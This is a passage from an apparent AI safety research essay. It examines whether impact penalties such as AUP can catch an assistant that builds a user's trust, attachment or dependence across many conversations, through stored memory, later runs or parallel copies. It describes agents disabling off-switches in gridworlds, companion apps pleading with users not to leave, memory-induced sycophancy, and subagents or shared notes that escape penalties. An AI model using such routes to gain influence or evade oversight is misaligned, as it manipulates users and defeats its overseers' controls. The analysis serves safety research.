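for the first conversation, and 0 for each later one. Longer rollouts and better models don't help, because they only estimate the gain more accurately. AUP takes the absolute value and gets 0.05.

Krakovna and colleagues tested whether a penalty should count only losses or gains as well, separately from other design choices, in a gridworld where the agent could disable an off-switch to stop the episode from ending early. They used the inaction baseline with two measures, relative reachability, which counts reachable states, and attainable utility, which counts achievable goals. With either measure, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses and left it alone when the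 penalty also counted gains.

The result depended on how shutdown worked. Krakovna and colleagues report that it does not hold in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck and the episode continues. Shutdown is also an unusually easy case for AUP, because the agent can do so much more when running than when off. A user's trust changes by only 0.05 at a time, and the penalty has to detect this change among all the other effects of a conversation.

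Some safety objectives could even reward an agent for gaining lasting influence over a user. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues reward an agent for its ability to complete possible future tasks, which falls when the agent causes side effects. This reward accounts for effects beyond the current task, as a penalty for lasting influence must. But many future tasks are easier if the user does what the agent tells her, so this reward, taken by itself, would favor building her trust.

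Counting gains has its own drawback, because the absolute value doesn't depend on why the user's trust increased. She may have good reason to trust an assistant that has been right for ten weeks, but the penalty in this example is 0.05 whether the assistant gained her trust with sound advice or with flattery.

### A baseline that starts again

Now suppose none of the earlier problems applies. Trust rises during the conversation, while the penalty can still measure it, and the penalty counts gains in what the assistant could achieve. The measured change is 0.05 in each conversation, half of the permitted 0.10. The assistant never exceeds the limit in any conversation, even though the total change is six times that limit.

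| Conversation | Trust before → after | Measured change if trust rises during the chat | Measured change if trust rises afterwards | Change since the first conversation began |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 → 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.25 → 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.30 → 0.35 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.60 |

The baseline rises with the user's trust. If it had stayed at 0.20, the assistant would have reached the limit in the second conversation and exceeded it in the third. Lindner and colleagues write the general form of the baseline as b(s₀, sₜ₋₁, t), a function of the episode's starting state, the previous state and the time. Earlier episodes can affect the baseline only through the new episode's starting state.

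Subtracting a penalty from the reward, instead of setting a fixed limit, works somewhat better. The twelve changes of 0.05 add up to 0.60, so the assistant is penalized for the whole increase. But it also earns a new reward in each conversation. Suppose a reply that builds trust earns 1, any other reply earns 0, and λ is 2. Raising trust by 0.60 in a single conversation would incur a penalty of 1.2, which is more than the reward. Raising it by 0.05 in each of twelve conversations incurs a penalty of 0.1 each time, for the same total of 1.2, but earns a total reward of 12.

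*Towards a New Impact Measure* shows that an agent can't lower its total penalty within an epoch by splitting an action into smaller ones. In the trust example, the total penalty doesn't fall either, but the assistant collects more reward to offset the penalty.

Turner noticed a similar problem on a smaller scale. The first version of the formula in the 2018 post used penalties only to grade future plans. If pressing a button might produce something useful, the agent would never plan to press it more than a few times, but it could make a new plan after each failure and might keep pressing until it succeeded. Turner fixed this by adding past penalties to the score of any plan that involved further action. The fix works only if something keeps a record of those penalties, and the decision rule in the post still resets with each epoch.

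Once the baseline has moved up, the assistant is also penalized for reducing the user's trust again. Suppose that in the twelfth conversation the assistant teaches the user to check its figures, and her trust falls from 0.75 to 0.55. Compared with doing nothing, this is a change of 0.20, which counts under loss-only measures as well as under AUP. It is twice the limit, although each of the eleven conversations that built up her trust stayed within it. If the baseline had stayed at 0.20, the same lesson would have reduced the deviation from 0.55 to 0.35.

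## Users who carry trust and dependence into later conversations

In the numerical example, the user's trust was one number that rose by the same amount each week. Real users carry more than trust into later conversations. One person returns because the assistant has usually been right, another because she would miss it, and another because she can no longer do the work herself. Designers have good reason to want the first kind of return and to worry about the last, but a developer who only counts visits can't tell the three users apart.

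### What a user can bring back

| What she brings back | Meaning | Sign in one conversation | Sign that takes weeks to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warranted trust | She acts on the assistant's advice about as readily as its record justifies | She asks for reasons and rejects a bad argument | She trusts it less after it makes mistakes |
| Misplaced trust | She acts on its advice more readily than its record justifies | She accepts a false or unsupported claim | Her confidence grows while its accuracy does not |
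| Attachment | She has an emotional bond with it | She calls it a friend, or is upset when the chat ends | Her distress grows, or appears when the model changes |
| Habitual reliance | She turns to it by default but could manage without it | She asks about something she could easily settle herself | She asks more often, and about more areas of her life |
| Loss of skill | She does a task worse alone than she would have if she had never used it | Very little, because the assistant does the task | She does worse on tests without it |
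| Dependence | She functions badly when she can't use it | She says she can't get through the day without it | She struggles during an outage or after losing access |

It's often impossible to tell from one conversation whether a user's trust is warranted, because a user who accepts a correct answer might also have accepted a wrong one. Experimenters can find out by varying the quality of the advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which few people adopted an AI system's moral advice when the system justified it badly, so people don't follow such advice blindly. It also describes a study in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for only 20 minutes.

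Attachment and dependence have clearer signs. In *Who's in Charge*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) graded both in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. On their attachment scale, a mildly attached user has pleasant routines with the assistant but keeps an independent sense of self-worth, while a severely attached one might write "I don't know who I am without you." Their single scale for reliance and dependency runs from habitual checking to being unable to function. The table splits that scale in two because a user can drop a mere habit with little trouble.

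Losing a skill isn't always a bad thing. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but now has GPS. In their view, the loss disempowers people only if they needed the skill to see the world accurately, or to judge and act by their own values. Losing the habit of checking her figures would probably disempower the weekly user, since that is how she knows the state of her finances.

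Users can bring both trust and dependence into later conversations. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes a man who talked several times with a chatbot called Psychologist about a girl he liked, and came to rely on it for further guidance. Another participant felt sad about venting to an AI because there seemed to be nobody else to talk to. A count of visits would not show that unhappiness.

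### A tutor, an adviser and a companion

A pupil who returns to an AI tutor because the lessons work has good reason to trust it, and a penalty on every increase in trust would discourage good teaching. But it is hard to tell whether the lessons work. Liu (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, reports randomized trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People performed better while they had AI assistance, but afterwards they performed significantly worse without it and were more likely to give up. Liu suggests that they had come to expect immediate answers and so did not get the experience of working through problems themselves.

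*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of people learning to solve logic puzzles, distinguishes how often learners ask for help from how much they still try to work out alone. A pupil could use an AI tutor every day without harm if she keeps doing her own reasoning. Her homework might look just like that of a pupil who copies the tutor's answers, so a teacher would have to test both without the tutor to tell them apart.

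An assistant that discourages its user from getting a second opinion does wrong even if its advice is sound, because it takes away her means of checking whether it deserves her trust. There are exceptions, such as warning her not to consult a known fraudster. But if a user consults nobody else, that doesn't prove her assistant discouraged her. Some of the most reliant users in Sharma and colleagues' data dismissed therapy or family as no help, and some avoided other support even though the assistant recommended it. An assistant can also displace other advisers without criticizing them. The weekly user may stop calling her accountant, for example, if the assistant answers faster than he does.

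A companion app that pleads with users not to leave is easier to judge. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examined 1,200 replies to farewell messages, 200 from each of six apps. A simulated user chatted for four turns before saying something like "I think I'll log off now." Two people sorted the replies and identified six manipulation tactics, such as implying that the user's departure would hurt the companion, or carrying on as if the user had never said goodbye. According to a review of the field, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), five of the six apps used such tactics, and the tactics significantly increased engagement. They give the user a reason to stay that is unrelated to any benefit to her. But she may not come back more attached the next week, and some users might leave for good because the pleading annoys them.

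Warmth alone isn't a sign of manipulation. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) compared chatbots that coached people to be more physically active over six weeks. Participants trusted the empathetic version more, and their step counts tended to be higher with it. If the difference in step counts is real, the extra trust served a goal the users had chosen. The evidence is thin, though, because 18 participants dropped out before the end.

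### Trials that lasted a month

The most detailed evidence that attachment builds up across conversations comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They adjusted the internal activity of an open language model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less *relationship-seeking*. At one extreme, the model joked, claimed feelings and showed a friendly interest in the user, while at the other it was cold and formal. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five settings, and to either personal topics or debates about government policy. Participants talked to the model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. In a second trial, 1,506 other people had only one session and answered questions again about a month later.

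Each week, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that they were sad their conversations were over. Those who talked to a relationship-seeking model scored 6.0 points higher on average than those who talked to a relationship-avoiding one. They also scored 2.7 points higher on reliance, which measured both whether they wanted to consult the AI between sessions and whether they had used its information or advice. By the end of the month, their stated likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future was 5.8 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.2 to 8.5. In the single-session trial, the difference a month later was 1.3 points, which was not statistically significant.

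Meanwhile, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding models after the first session, but only 4 points more after the twentieth. They never rated the relationship-seeking models significantly more helpful, so better help can't easily explain the extra attachment. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between "wanting" and "liking", which also occurs in addiction. They classified 23% of participants as wanting the AI more while liking it less, and estimated that one additional person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one. This classification reflects whether people's ratings rose or fell and isn't a diagnosis of dependence.

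The topic of conversation had a larger effect on reliance than the model's manner did. In the first week, people who discussed personal matters scored 7.2 points higher on reliance than people who debated policy, and in the fourth week they scored 10.1 points higher. This widening gap is the trial's clearest sign of reliance growing from week to week. However, one of the two questions behind the score asked whether participants had acted on the AI's advice, and a debate about government policy gives people little advice to act on.

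The trial found no measurable effect of relationship-seeking on emotional or social health. The estimate for emotional health was zero, with a confidence interval of 0.05 standard deviations on either side. Participants were paid to attend, so their return each day is weak evidence of what they would have chosen to do without payment. Saying goodbye to the AI at the end was optional and took extra time, and 44% did it. The odds were about twice as high as in the single-session trial, but Kirk and colleagues had not randomly assigned people between the two trials. Averaged over the settings, relationship-seeking models did not produce significantly more goodbyes than relationship-avoiding ones.

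Researchers at MIT and OpenAI found less in a trial of similar length. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use a chatbot for four weeks, exchanging over 300,000 messages. They varied whether people used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and whether the conversations were personal, non-personal or open-ended. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the AI and problematic use. 404 Media mentions an apparent early benefit for loneliness from some kinds of use, but the abstract on the MIT Media Lab's website reports no significant effect of any assigned condition.

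People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes in every condition. Their amount of use wasn't randomly assigned, so heavy use might have made people lonelier, or lonelier people might have used the chatbot more. People who already trusted the chatbot and found it socially attractive were also more emotionally dependent on it, but again it's unclear which caused which.

The two trials don't really contradict each other, because they tested different things. Kirk and colleagues changed how much the model behaved like a friend, while Fang and colleagues changed the mode and type of conversation. The second trial was also less able to detect small effects. Its three modes and three conversation types left only about 110 people in each combination, so an average difference of three points could easily go unnoticed.

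Averages can also hide large changes in a few people. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports on the same trial, along with an automated analysis of over 3 million ChatGPT conversations and a survey of over 4,000 users. The researchers found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. If attachment is this uneven, a penalty that limits the average change per user could allow severe dependence in a small group.

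### Other people, and longer periods

Some of the change may appear in how users deal with other people. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) draws on a longitudinal OpenAI study whose participants at first preferred people to AI for emotional support. After a month of routine conversation with a general-purpose AI system, their preferences had shifted meaningfully towards AI, although nobody had prompted the system to offer such support. The paper argues that regulators should look at how interactions add up over time instead of looking at each one separately.

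*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) covers five preregistered studies with 3,075 people in total. "Sycophantic" here describes an AI that flatters or agrees too readily. In one study, participants talked to an AI every other day for three weeks while the researchers tracked their attitudes to their own relationships. A single chat could hardly reveal the result in the title, that human contact came to feel harder and less rewarding over time.

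Few studies last longer than a month. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and followed up about a year later. Sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being, which the study links to less interaction with other people. But only 439 participants answered the second survey, and they may differ from the rest in ways the study's statistical correction doesn't capture. The study also didn't assign anyone to use the app, so something else may have caused the lower well-being. By then, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots altogether. Attachment can therefore fade or end, and a penalty that treats every increase in attachment as permanent would overstate the influence.

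Other findings are reassuring. The review of companion apps describes a preregistered trial that randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming than the AI companion. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) summarizes experiments in which AI companions temporarily reduced loneliness, especially when users felt heard, and structured mental health programs that reduced anxiety.

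It is less clear how long such benefits last. Metko summarizes a trial by Li and colleagues that compared a chatbot with human contact. The chatbot could improve mood immediately, while human contact did more to reduce loneliness over time. A user whose mood lifts every evening may reasonably feel that the chatbot is helping her, and it may well be helping in the short term.

### How GPT-4o's users influenced OpenAI

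A user who depends on an AI system may press other people to keep it running, so the system can influence people who never talk to it. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Users protested, many of them under the hashtag #keep4o, and described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that the backlash was severe enough for OpenAI to temporarily restore the model for paying users. In early 2026, OpenAI announced that access to GPT-4o through its API, the interface for outside software, would end that February.

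The protesters had various reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) coded 1,482 posts and found signs of emotional attachment in 402 (27%). Only 93 posts combined attachment with a practical dependence on the model. Other users had built their work around GPT-4o's quirks, or objected that a company had taken away a tool they were paying for. In the comments that *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected, one Japanese user said they had "cried all morning", while an English-speaking user complained that the new version struggled with reasoning.

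Users also organized to keep the model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,000 posts by theme, and about 11% concerned this kind of collective action, while almost 10% concerned users' rights and the governance of AI. These users were trying to change a decision that was OpenAI's to make, and they succeeded for a time. OpenAI brought the model back for paying users, so fear of losing subscribers was probably part of the reason.

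In the gridworld tests, to avoid shutdown an agent had to disable the off-switch on its own. GPT-4o stayed available for longer without any such action because its users objected to its removal. An AUP-style penalty would count this as a gain in the model's power, but the gain came from many separate conversations and had no visible effect until OpenAI tried to replace the model.

One researcher quoted in *Empathy Is Not What Changed* treats users' attachment to a model as a safety concern, because a model that responds well to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This could happen even if the model didn't aim for it. Customers have protested the loss of many products that had no aims, and GPT-4o's users could have become loyal simply because they liked its manner or had learned how to work with it.

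The posts record what users felt and demanded, so they can't show that GPT-4o intended to win defenders. Better evidence would be conversations in which the model urged users, without prompting, to campaign for it, especially if it did so more often after learning that it would be retired. Loyal users also had limited power to protect GPT-4o, since their protests delayed its retirement but did not prevent it.

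### What a reviewer of single conversations would notice

Sharma and colleagues' study itself reviewed single conversations. One model screened out conversations of little relevance, and another graded the rest on scales such as attachment and dependence. Over 95% of its grades fell within one level of a human's. The review found people who consulted the assistant compulsively over hundreds of messages, and who asked it whether to shower or eat first. It would also easily have detected a companion that pleads at every farewell, or an assistant that tells its user to ignore her doctor.

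The same review captured much less of what happened after a chat. In only 0.018% of conversations did it find signs that a user had acted against her own values because of the assistant. Usually, she had come back to say she regretted sending a message it had drafted. The figure leaves out users who regretted a message but never mentioned it. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they examined each conversation in isolation, and that judging whether people act on advice requires context from several conversations. Relying on users' ratings might even have misled a reviewer, because conversations with a moderate or severe potential to disempower the user received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

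In Kirk and colleagues' trial, a reviewer could have marked the relationship-seeking model's jokes and claims of feeling as too familiar, but the growth in attachment would have been much harder to notice. Sadness at the end of the week's conversations rose by an average of 1.9 points a week across all the models, or less than 0.4 points per conversation. Most of this rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access.

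In Liu's trials, a reviewer would probably have preferred the sessions with AI help, since people performed better in them. The harm appeared only afterwards, when they had to work alone. Transcripts from the year-long Character.AI study would likewise not show that a user had stopped seeing friends, unless she mentioned it.

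## Stored memory and later agent instances

Everything in the previous section survived in the user's mind or habits, but an assistant can also retain information between conversations. *From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model's temporary working data is discarded when an interaction ends, so anything the user said is lost unless a program gives it to the model again, which is what a memory feature does.

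### How a memory feature writes and reads

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the process with two formulas. Let M be the store of remembered statements and U the user's input in one session, including any documents she attaches. A writer W adds new statements to the store:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

In a later session she sends a new input U′. A retriever R picks statements from the store, and the model G produces a reply y from both:

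y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

Suppose the weekly user mentions in week one that she hates spreadsheets, and the writer saves "User dislikes checking figures herself." When she asks about refinancing a loan in week two, the model receives that statement along with her question.

The writer can be the model itself, issuing a command to save something, or a separate program that reads the conversation and decides what to keep. The retriever can search the store for statements that resemble the new question, but it doesn't have to. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that system prompts extracted by outsiders suggest ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually place a fixed set of memories before the model at the start of each conversation. These memories are typically facts about the user and her preferences. ChatGPT may extract them at every turn, and Claude at the end of a session.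 Much of this is second-hand, and *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) notes that there is little transparency about how commercial systems build and use such profiles.

Asking an assistant to forget something doesn't always work. *GATEMEM* (2026) tested assistants that several people share in a hospital, office, school or household, using 91 simulated histories of about 223 turns each. After someone explicitly asked for a detail to be deleted, the test checked whether later questions could still get the assistant to reveal it. No method combined usefulness, control over who may see what, and reliable forgetting. The test covers only what the assistant reveals, so passing it would not prove that the provider had erased the data.

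A stored memory can also keep affecting replies after the user has changed or withdrawn the information in it. Uddin and colleagues simulated users over a week, a month and a quarter. In the quarterly version, each user's memory store went through an average of 1,171 changes, 37% of which were updates or deletions. The models and memory systems they tested frequently relied on the outdated or withdrawn information.

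### Why episodes are no longer independent

Training in episodes usually assumes that each episode starts afresh. Write s₀(k) for the first state of episode k. The usual assumption is

s₀(k+1) ~ μ

where μ is a fixed distribution of starting states that doesn't depend on anything the agent did in episode k. With a memory feature, the first state has two parts, the store and the new question q:

s₀(k+1) = (Mₖ, qₖ₊₁)

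Mₖ = Mₖ₋₁ ∪ W(conversation k, Mₖ₋₁)

Conversation k includes the assistant's replies. If different replies lead the writer to save different statements, the first state of episode k+1 depends on the agent's actions in episode k. This is true even if the user's next question is completely random and her trust and habits haven't changed.

In an invented example, a user does what the assistant asks with probability 0.20. In week one, the assistant draws her into talking about her daughter, and the writer saves a note that she worries about paying for college. An assistant that can read this note could phrase its requests so that she agrees with probability 0.30. The note adds nothing to what the assistant can achieve before the week-one conversation ends, so an AUP-style penalty with an auxiliary goal of compliance is 0. In week two, the assistant has the note whether it acts or does nothing,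 so the value is 0.30 in both cases and the penalty for the note is again 0. The penalty therefore never includes the gain of 0.10, which comes entirely from what the assistant knows about the user, since she is no more trusting than before.

A separate writer makes the problem worse. If the user volunteers her worry and the assistant does nothing, the writer may save the note anyway. The comparison with inaction would then show no difference, even with a year-long penalty window, because the note would exist in both futures. The designers wanted to limit the system's influence over the user, and the writer is part of the system, although the result is arguably right for the agent alone, since it didn't cause the note.

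Whether memory crosses an episode boundary depends on where designers put the boundary. In *GATEMEM*, each history is one episode, and the memory store starts empty and changes turn by turn, so memory is ordinary state inside the episode. If each conversation were an episode, the same store would cross dozens of boundaries. A store is much easier to examine than a person's habits, because a developer can read it, copy it, or run the same question with and without it.

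### PersistBench

The experiments that do this show that stored statements can change replies a great deal. *PersistBench* contains 500 sets of memories, each paired with a question. In 200 of them, memories from one part of the user's life are irrelevant to a question about another, and the model fails if it uses them. Pulipaka and colleagues call this *cross-domain leakage*. Another 200 test for *memory-induced sycophancy*, where the question calls for an objective answer but the memories record a belief or self-image that the model might defer to. In the last 100, the model needs the memories to answer well, so it can't score well overall by ignoring them all.

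Each set has between 4 and 16 memories. Pulipaka and colleagues put each set in a realistic system prompt, gave the questions to 18 models, and had another model grade the replies from 1 to 5, counting 3 or more as a failure on the first two tests. The median failure rate was 53% for leakage and about 98% for sycophancy. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate on both, at 4% and 59%. Memories about education and formative experiences leaked into answers about health 61% of the time, the highest rate between any two subjects.

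These rates count a sample as failed if any one of three replies failed. With only one reply per sample, the medians fall to 28% and about 87%. The samples are also hard by design, because an automated search looked for combinations that made several models fail, and people then checked the results for realism. The figures therefore indicate how easily memories can mislead a model, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use. In roughly 78% of cases, the grader agreed with a human about whether a reply failed. The commercial models tested are no longer their developers' newest.

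Two controls provide stronger evidence that the memories cause the failures. On a subset of 50 samples, Pulipaka and colleagues replaced each set of memories with one from another sample and kept the question the same. The sycophancy failure rate, which had ranged from 59% to 100% across models, fell to between 6% and 42%. In a separate test, five models answered all 200 sycophancy questions with no memories and still failed about 30% of the time on average. Some of those failures may be grading errors, because the grader could see the memories even when the model couldn't and might have mistaken coincidental agreement with them for deference.

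When a filter passed the model only memories that closely resembled the question, leakage fell from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but failures on questions that needed the memories rose from 20% to 97%. This is much the same trade-off as raising λ in SafeLife until the agent stops moving. A prompt that told models to sort memories by relevance and never to treat the user's opinions as facts gave a better balance.

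### Does memory make assistants more agreeable?

Most studies find that stored memory affects later agent instances, though the size of the effect varies widely. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated conversations in which a user defends a misconception, then asked a related question in a new session. They measured how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the user's wrong answer. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation. When it received notes from one of three commercial memory systems instead, it switched 18.1%, 34.3% or 41.2% of the time, depending on the system. On science and medicine questions, it switched 1.1% of the time with the whole conversation and at most 3.7% with notes.

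A few notes misled models more than the full transcript they came from. Bensal and colleagues trace this mainly to the memory writer, which tends to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction. With Mem0, the system that produced the 41.2%, the rate was almost the same whether the assistant had supported the user's mistake (43.7%) or argued against it (42.1%), but it fell to 6.9% if the user had admitted the mistake. The same systems also passed on correct beliefs, and models followed those too, correcting their answers to 72–87% of the moral questions they had at first got wrong.

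This matters for penalties because every reply can be blameless. The weekly assistant might warn its user in week one to keep checking her figures. If the store keeps only "User thinks checking figures is a waste of time", the assistant may go along with her in week two, even though a reviewer who read the first conversation would find good advice.

Models can also err when the right notes reach them. In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that, across three memory systems, 61–62% of errors came after the system had retrieved the relevant memory. When they placed a familiar but wrong belief before factual questions, one model's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 40.2%, and its rate of sycophantic answers rose from 24.3% to 52.3%. Asking the model "Are you sure?" generally made results worse. An instruction to use memory cautiously helped when memory conflicted with evidence,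 but it reduced performance by 13–21% on tasks where the user's preferences should have counted.

All these conversations were synthetic, but Jain and colleagues used real ones from 38 American students who spent two weeks with a chatbot and sent it about 90 queries each. The researchers condensed each student's history into a memory profile and gave it to five models, along with ten accounts of personal conflicts in which an online forum had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the narrator was at all at fault. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave sycophantic replies 30% of the time without context, and the profiles raised that rate by an estimated 45 percentage points. The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. The rates for GPT 5.1 and Llama 4 Scout did not change significantly.

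*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) disagrees more directly. It reports that personalization generally made models more emotionally validating. It also made them more independent of the user's view when they acted as advisers, but more accommodating when they acted as peers. On questions with objective answers, personalization didn't add to the harm that ordinary sycophancy already did, which is hard to reconcile with Xiang and colleagues' results. A likely reason for the difference is that Xiang and colleagues chose memories that pointed to a particular wrong answer, while a general profile of a person is usually irrelevant to factual questions.

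It's also unclear how much of the effect comes from knowing the user. Jain and colleagues found that synthetic conversations unrelated to the student raised agreement by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama. They suspect that the instruction to personalize may matter more than the user's details. The results from *PersistBench* suggest the opposite, since swapping in someone else's memories had much less effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) proposes a cleaner test, in which a model gets the same question with no profile, with the user's own profile and with another person's. If the two profiles have the same effect, any description of a person is enough to make a model more agreeable.

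These studies show that what a user says in one session can change how the assistant treats her in the next. An impact penalty's baseline for the next session already includes that change. The studies don't show whether she then trusts or relies on the assistant more, which would complete a feedback loop. Jain and colleagues say they did not investigate such effects on users, and the month-long trials of attachment did not vary memory. I expect an assistant that remembers and agrees to be easier to rely on, but nobody has measured the whole loop.

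Agents that maintain their own files can also affect later runs through those files. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) is a benchmark for agents that write a user's claim into a lasting profile or a *skill*, a stored procedure the agent can reuse. A skill can affect what the agent does in a later run as well as what it says.

### Which agent does the penalty measure?

AUP measures what "the agent" could achieve. In a gridworld, it's obvious what that refers to because there is only one agent. But when the weekly assistant leaves a note, a new run of the model reads it in a new conversation. The designers have to decide whether that run's abilities count as the first run's.

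If later runs don't count as the same agent, leaving a note for them incurs no penalty, because the first run can achieve nothing after it ends. The designers could instead count every run of the same model, but this fails when the developer replaces the model with a new version that reads the same store. They could count anything that reads the store, but then even a note that the user is allergic to nuts makes "the agent" more capable, since the next run can plan her meals better. A memory feature is meant to make later runs more capable, so penalizing every such gain would penalize the feature's intended use.

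Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, raised a more general form of this problem in a series of posts on subagents and impact measures (2020). His objection is that an agent can build a second agent, a *subagent*, and escape the penalty by leaving the work to it. Suppose that the first agent's attainable value for an auxiliary goal is 10 after a no-op. It builds a subagent that could achieve 100, with instructions to pursue the original task and also to hold its builder back so that the builder's own value stays at 10. The penalty is

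|10 − 10| = 0

even though the two together can do ten times as much as before. Relative reachability has the same weakness, because it counts the states that the agent itself can reach.

AUP would penalize building the subagent if the builder could give it orders for even one step, because the builder's attainable value would jump from 10 to 100, making the penalty for that step 90. It would not penalize building a subagent that takes no orders and restrains its builder from the start. Inaction rollouts would not help much. They would simulate the subagent's later behavior, but AUP would still compare only what the builder could achieve at the end, which is still 10.

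Turner suggested in 2020 penalizing gains in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal. A subagent that does the agent's task well increases that ability, even if the agent can do little itself. This is a better answer, but under stepwise inaction the penalty applies only once, when the agent builds the subagent. After that, the subagent keeps working whether or not the agent acts, so it is part of the baseline.

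One could also compare states of the world instead of measuring a particular agent's abilities. Who caused a change then doesn't matter, provided that the comparison goes back to before the subagent existed. However, someone must again decide which features of the world to compare, which AUP was meant to avoid, and comparing only what happens can miss influence that nobody has used yet. Measuring what people can still do, as the proposals based on human power would, also avoids the need to tell the agents apart.

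The next run of a language model assistant is a ready-made subagent, because the developer starts it anyway. The first run doesn't have to build it, hide it or be restrained by it, and only has to leave something useful in the store. This makes one objection much weaker than it was in 2020, when a skeptic could have said that building a capable subagent is hard and that an agent able to do it could probably defeat the penalty in some easier way. The assistant also doesn't need a plan to escape the penalty, since keeping good notes for honest reasons has the same effect on the formula.

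The analogy has limits. Armstrong's subagent is built to pursue its builder's goal, whereas a later run follows its own instructions and may ignore the notes it finds. The developer can also delete the stored memory before the later run starts.

### Copies that run at the same time

Deleting the store between runs does nothing about copies that run side by side. Write Bₜ for whatever they can all read and write at time t, such as a folder or a message board. The next state of copy i then depends on the other copies as well as on its own action:

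sₜ₊₁(i) = f(sₜ(i), aₜ(i), Bₜ)

State passed between episodes appears in the first state of the later one, so designers can look for it there. But state shared between copies can change at any step during an episode, and what one copy writes looks like any other environmental event to the rest.

A longer penalty window doesn't solve this. Suppose ten copies of an assistant are each about to post the same useful fact about a user, and one post is enough to make it available to everyone. If any one copy did nothing, the other nine would still post the fact, so each copy's penalty relative to a no-op is 0, even though together the copies made the fact available. The penalties can also be too high. If two copies each hold half of a plan and neither half is useful alone, there would be no effect if either copy did nothing. Each copy is therefore penalized for the whole effect, and the penalties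 add up to twice the effect. To get the total right, designers would have to compare what all the copies do with what would happen if all of them did nothing.

Developers would also have to know which copies of an agent can communicate. Suppose a developer runs a thousand copies and believes they are isolated, but all of them can write to the same folder. The developer would see no reason to compare them as a group, and a penalty computed separately for each copy would treat every message from another copy as part of the baseline.

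## The case that myopic training prevents cross-episode cultivation

*Myopic training* rewards an action only for its immediate or within-episode results, so the assistant gets no reward for building trust that becomes useful a month later. Supporters hope, roughly, that an assistant trained this way would never learn to cultivate influence over many conversations. If this worked, an impact penalty that stops when the conversation ends would miss much less.

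### The argument

The case for myopic training has four steps:

1. Each training update responds only to results within the episode in which the model acted.
2. Cultivating a user's trust or dependence pays off only in later episodes, and costs something in the present one.
3. Training therefore does not favor cultivation.
4. The deployed model behaves as it was trained to behave, so it does not cultivate its users.

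Training on today's rating alone discourages the reply in the earlier example because it lowers that rating by a point, even though it adds 4.5 points to later ratings. If the reply didn't lower today's rating, training would neither encourage nor discourage it, and the assistant might pick up the habit by chance.

This section examines only the first premise, about what the updates respond to. The next two sections test whether cultivation has an immediate downside, whether training then fails to favor it, and whether a deployed model behaves as trained.

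The first premise is about the incentivized episode, which can be longer than what designers call an episode. The premise is plausible, since plain policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly towards actions that earned more reward, passed the test for myopia described in the next section. But a developer has to make it true, and two designs show what that requires.

### A sealed room

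*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), an agent designed so that it can't affect the outside world until its episode is over. BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. At each step, the agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types a response and enters a reward between 0 and 1.

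No information can leave the room while its only door is closed. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and the agent gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. If the operator stays, the episode ends at a time limit. Only an operator can start the next episode, and starting it locks the door again.

At step j of episode i, which has m steps, the agent picks its action to maximize

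E[r(i, j) + r(i, j+1) + … + r(i, m−1)]

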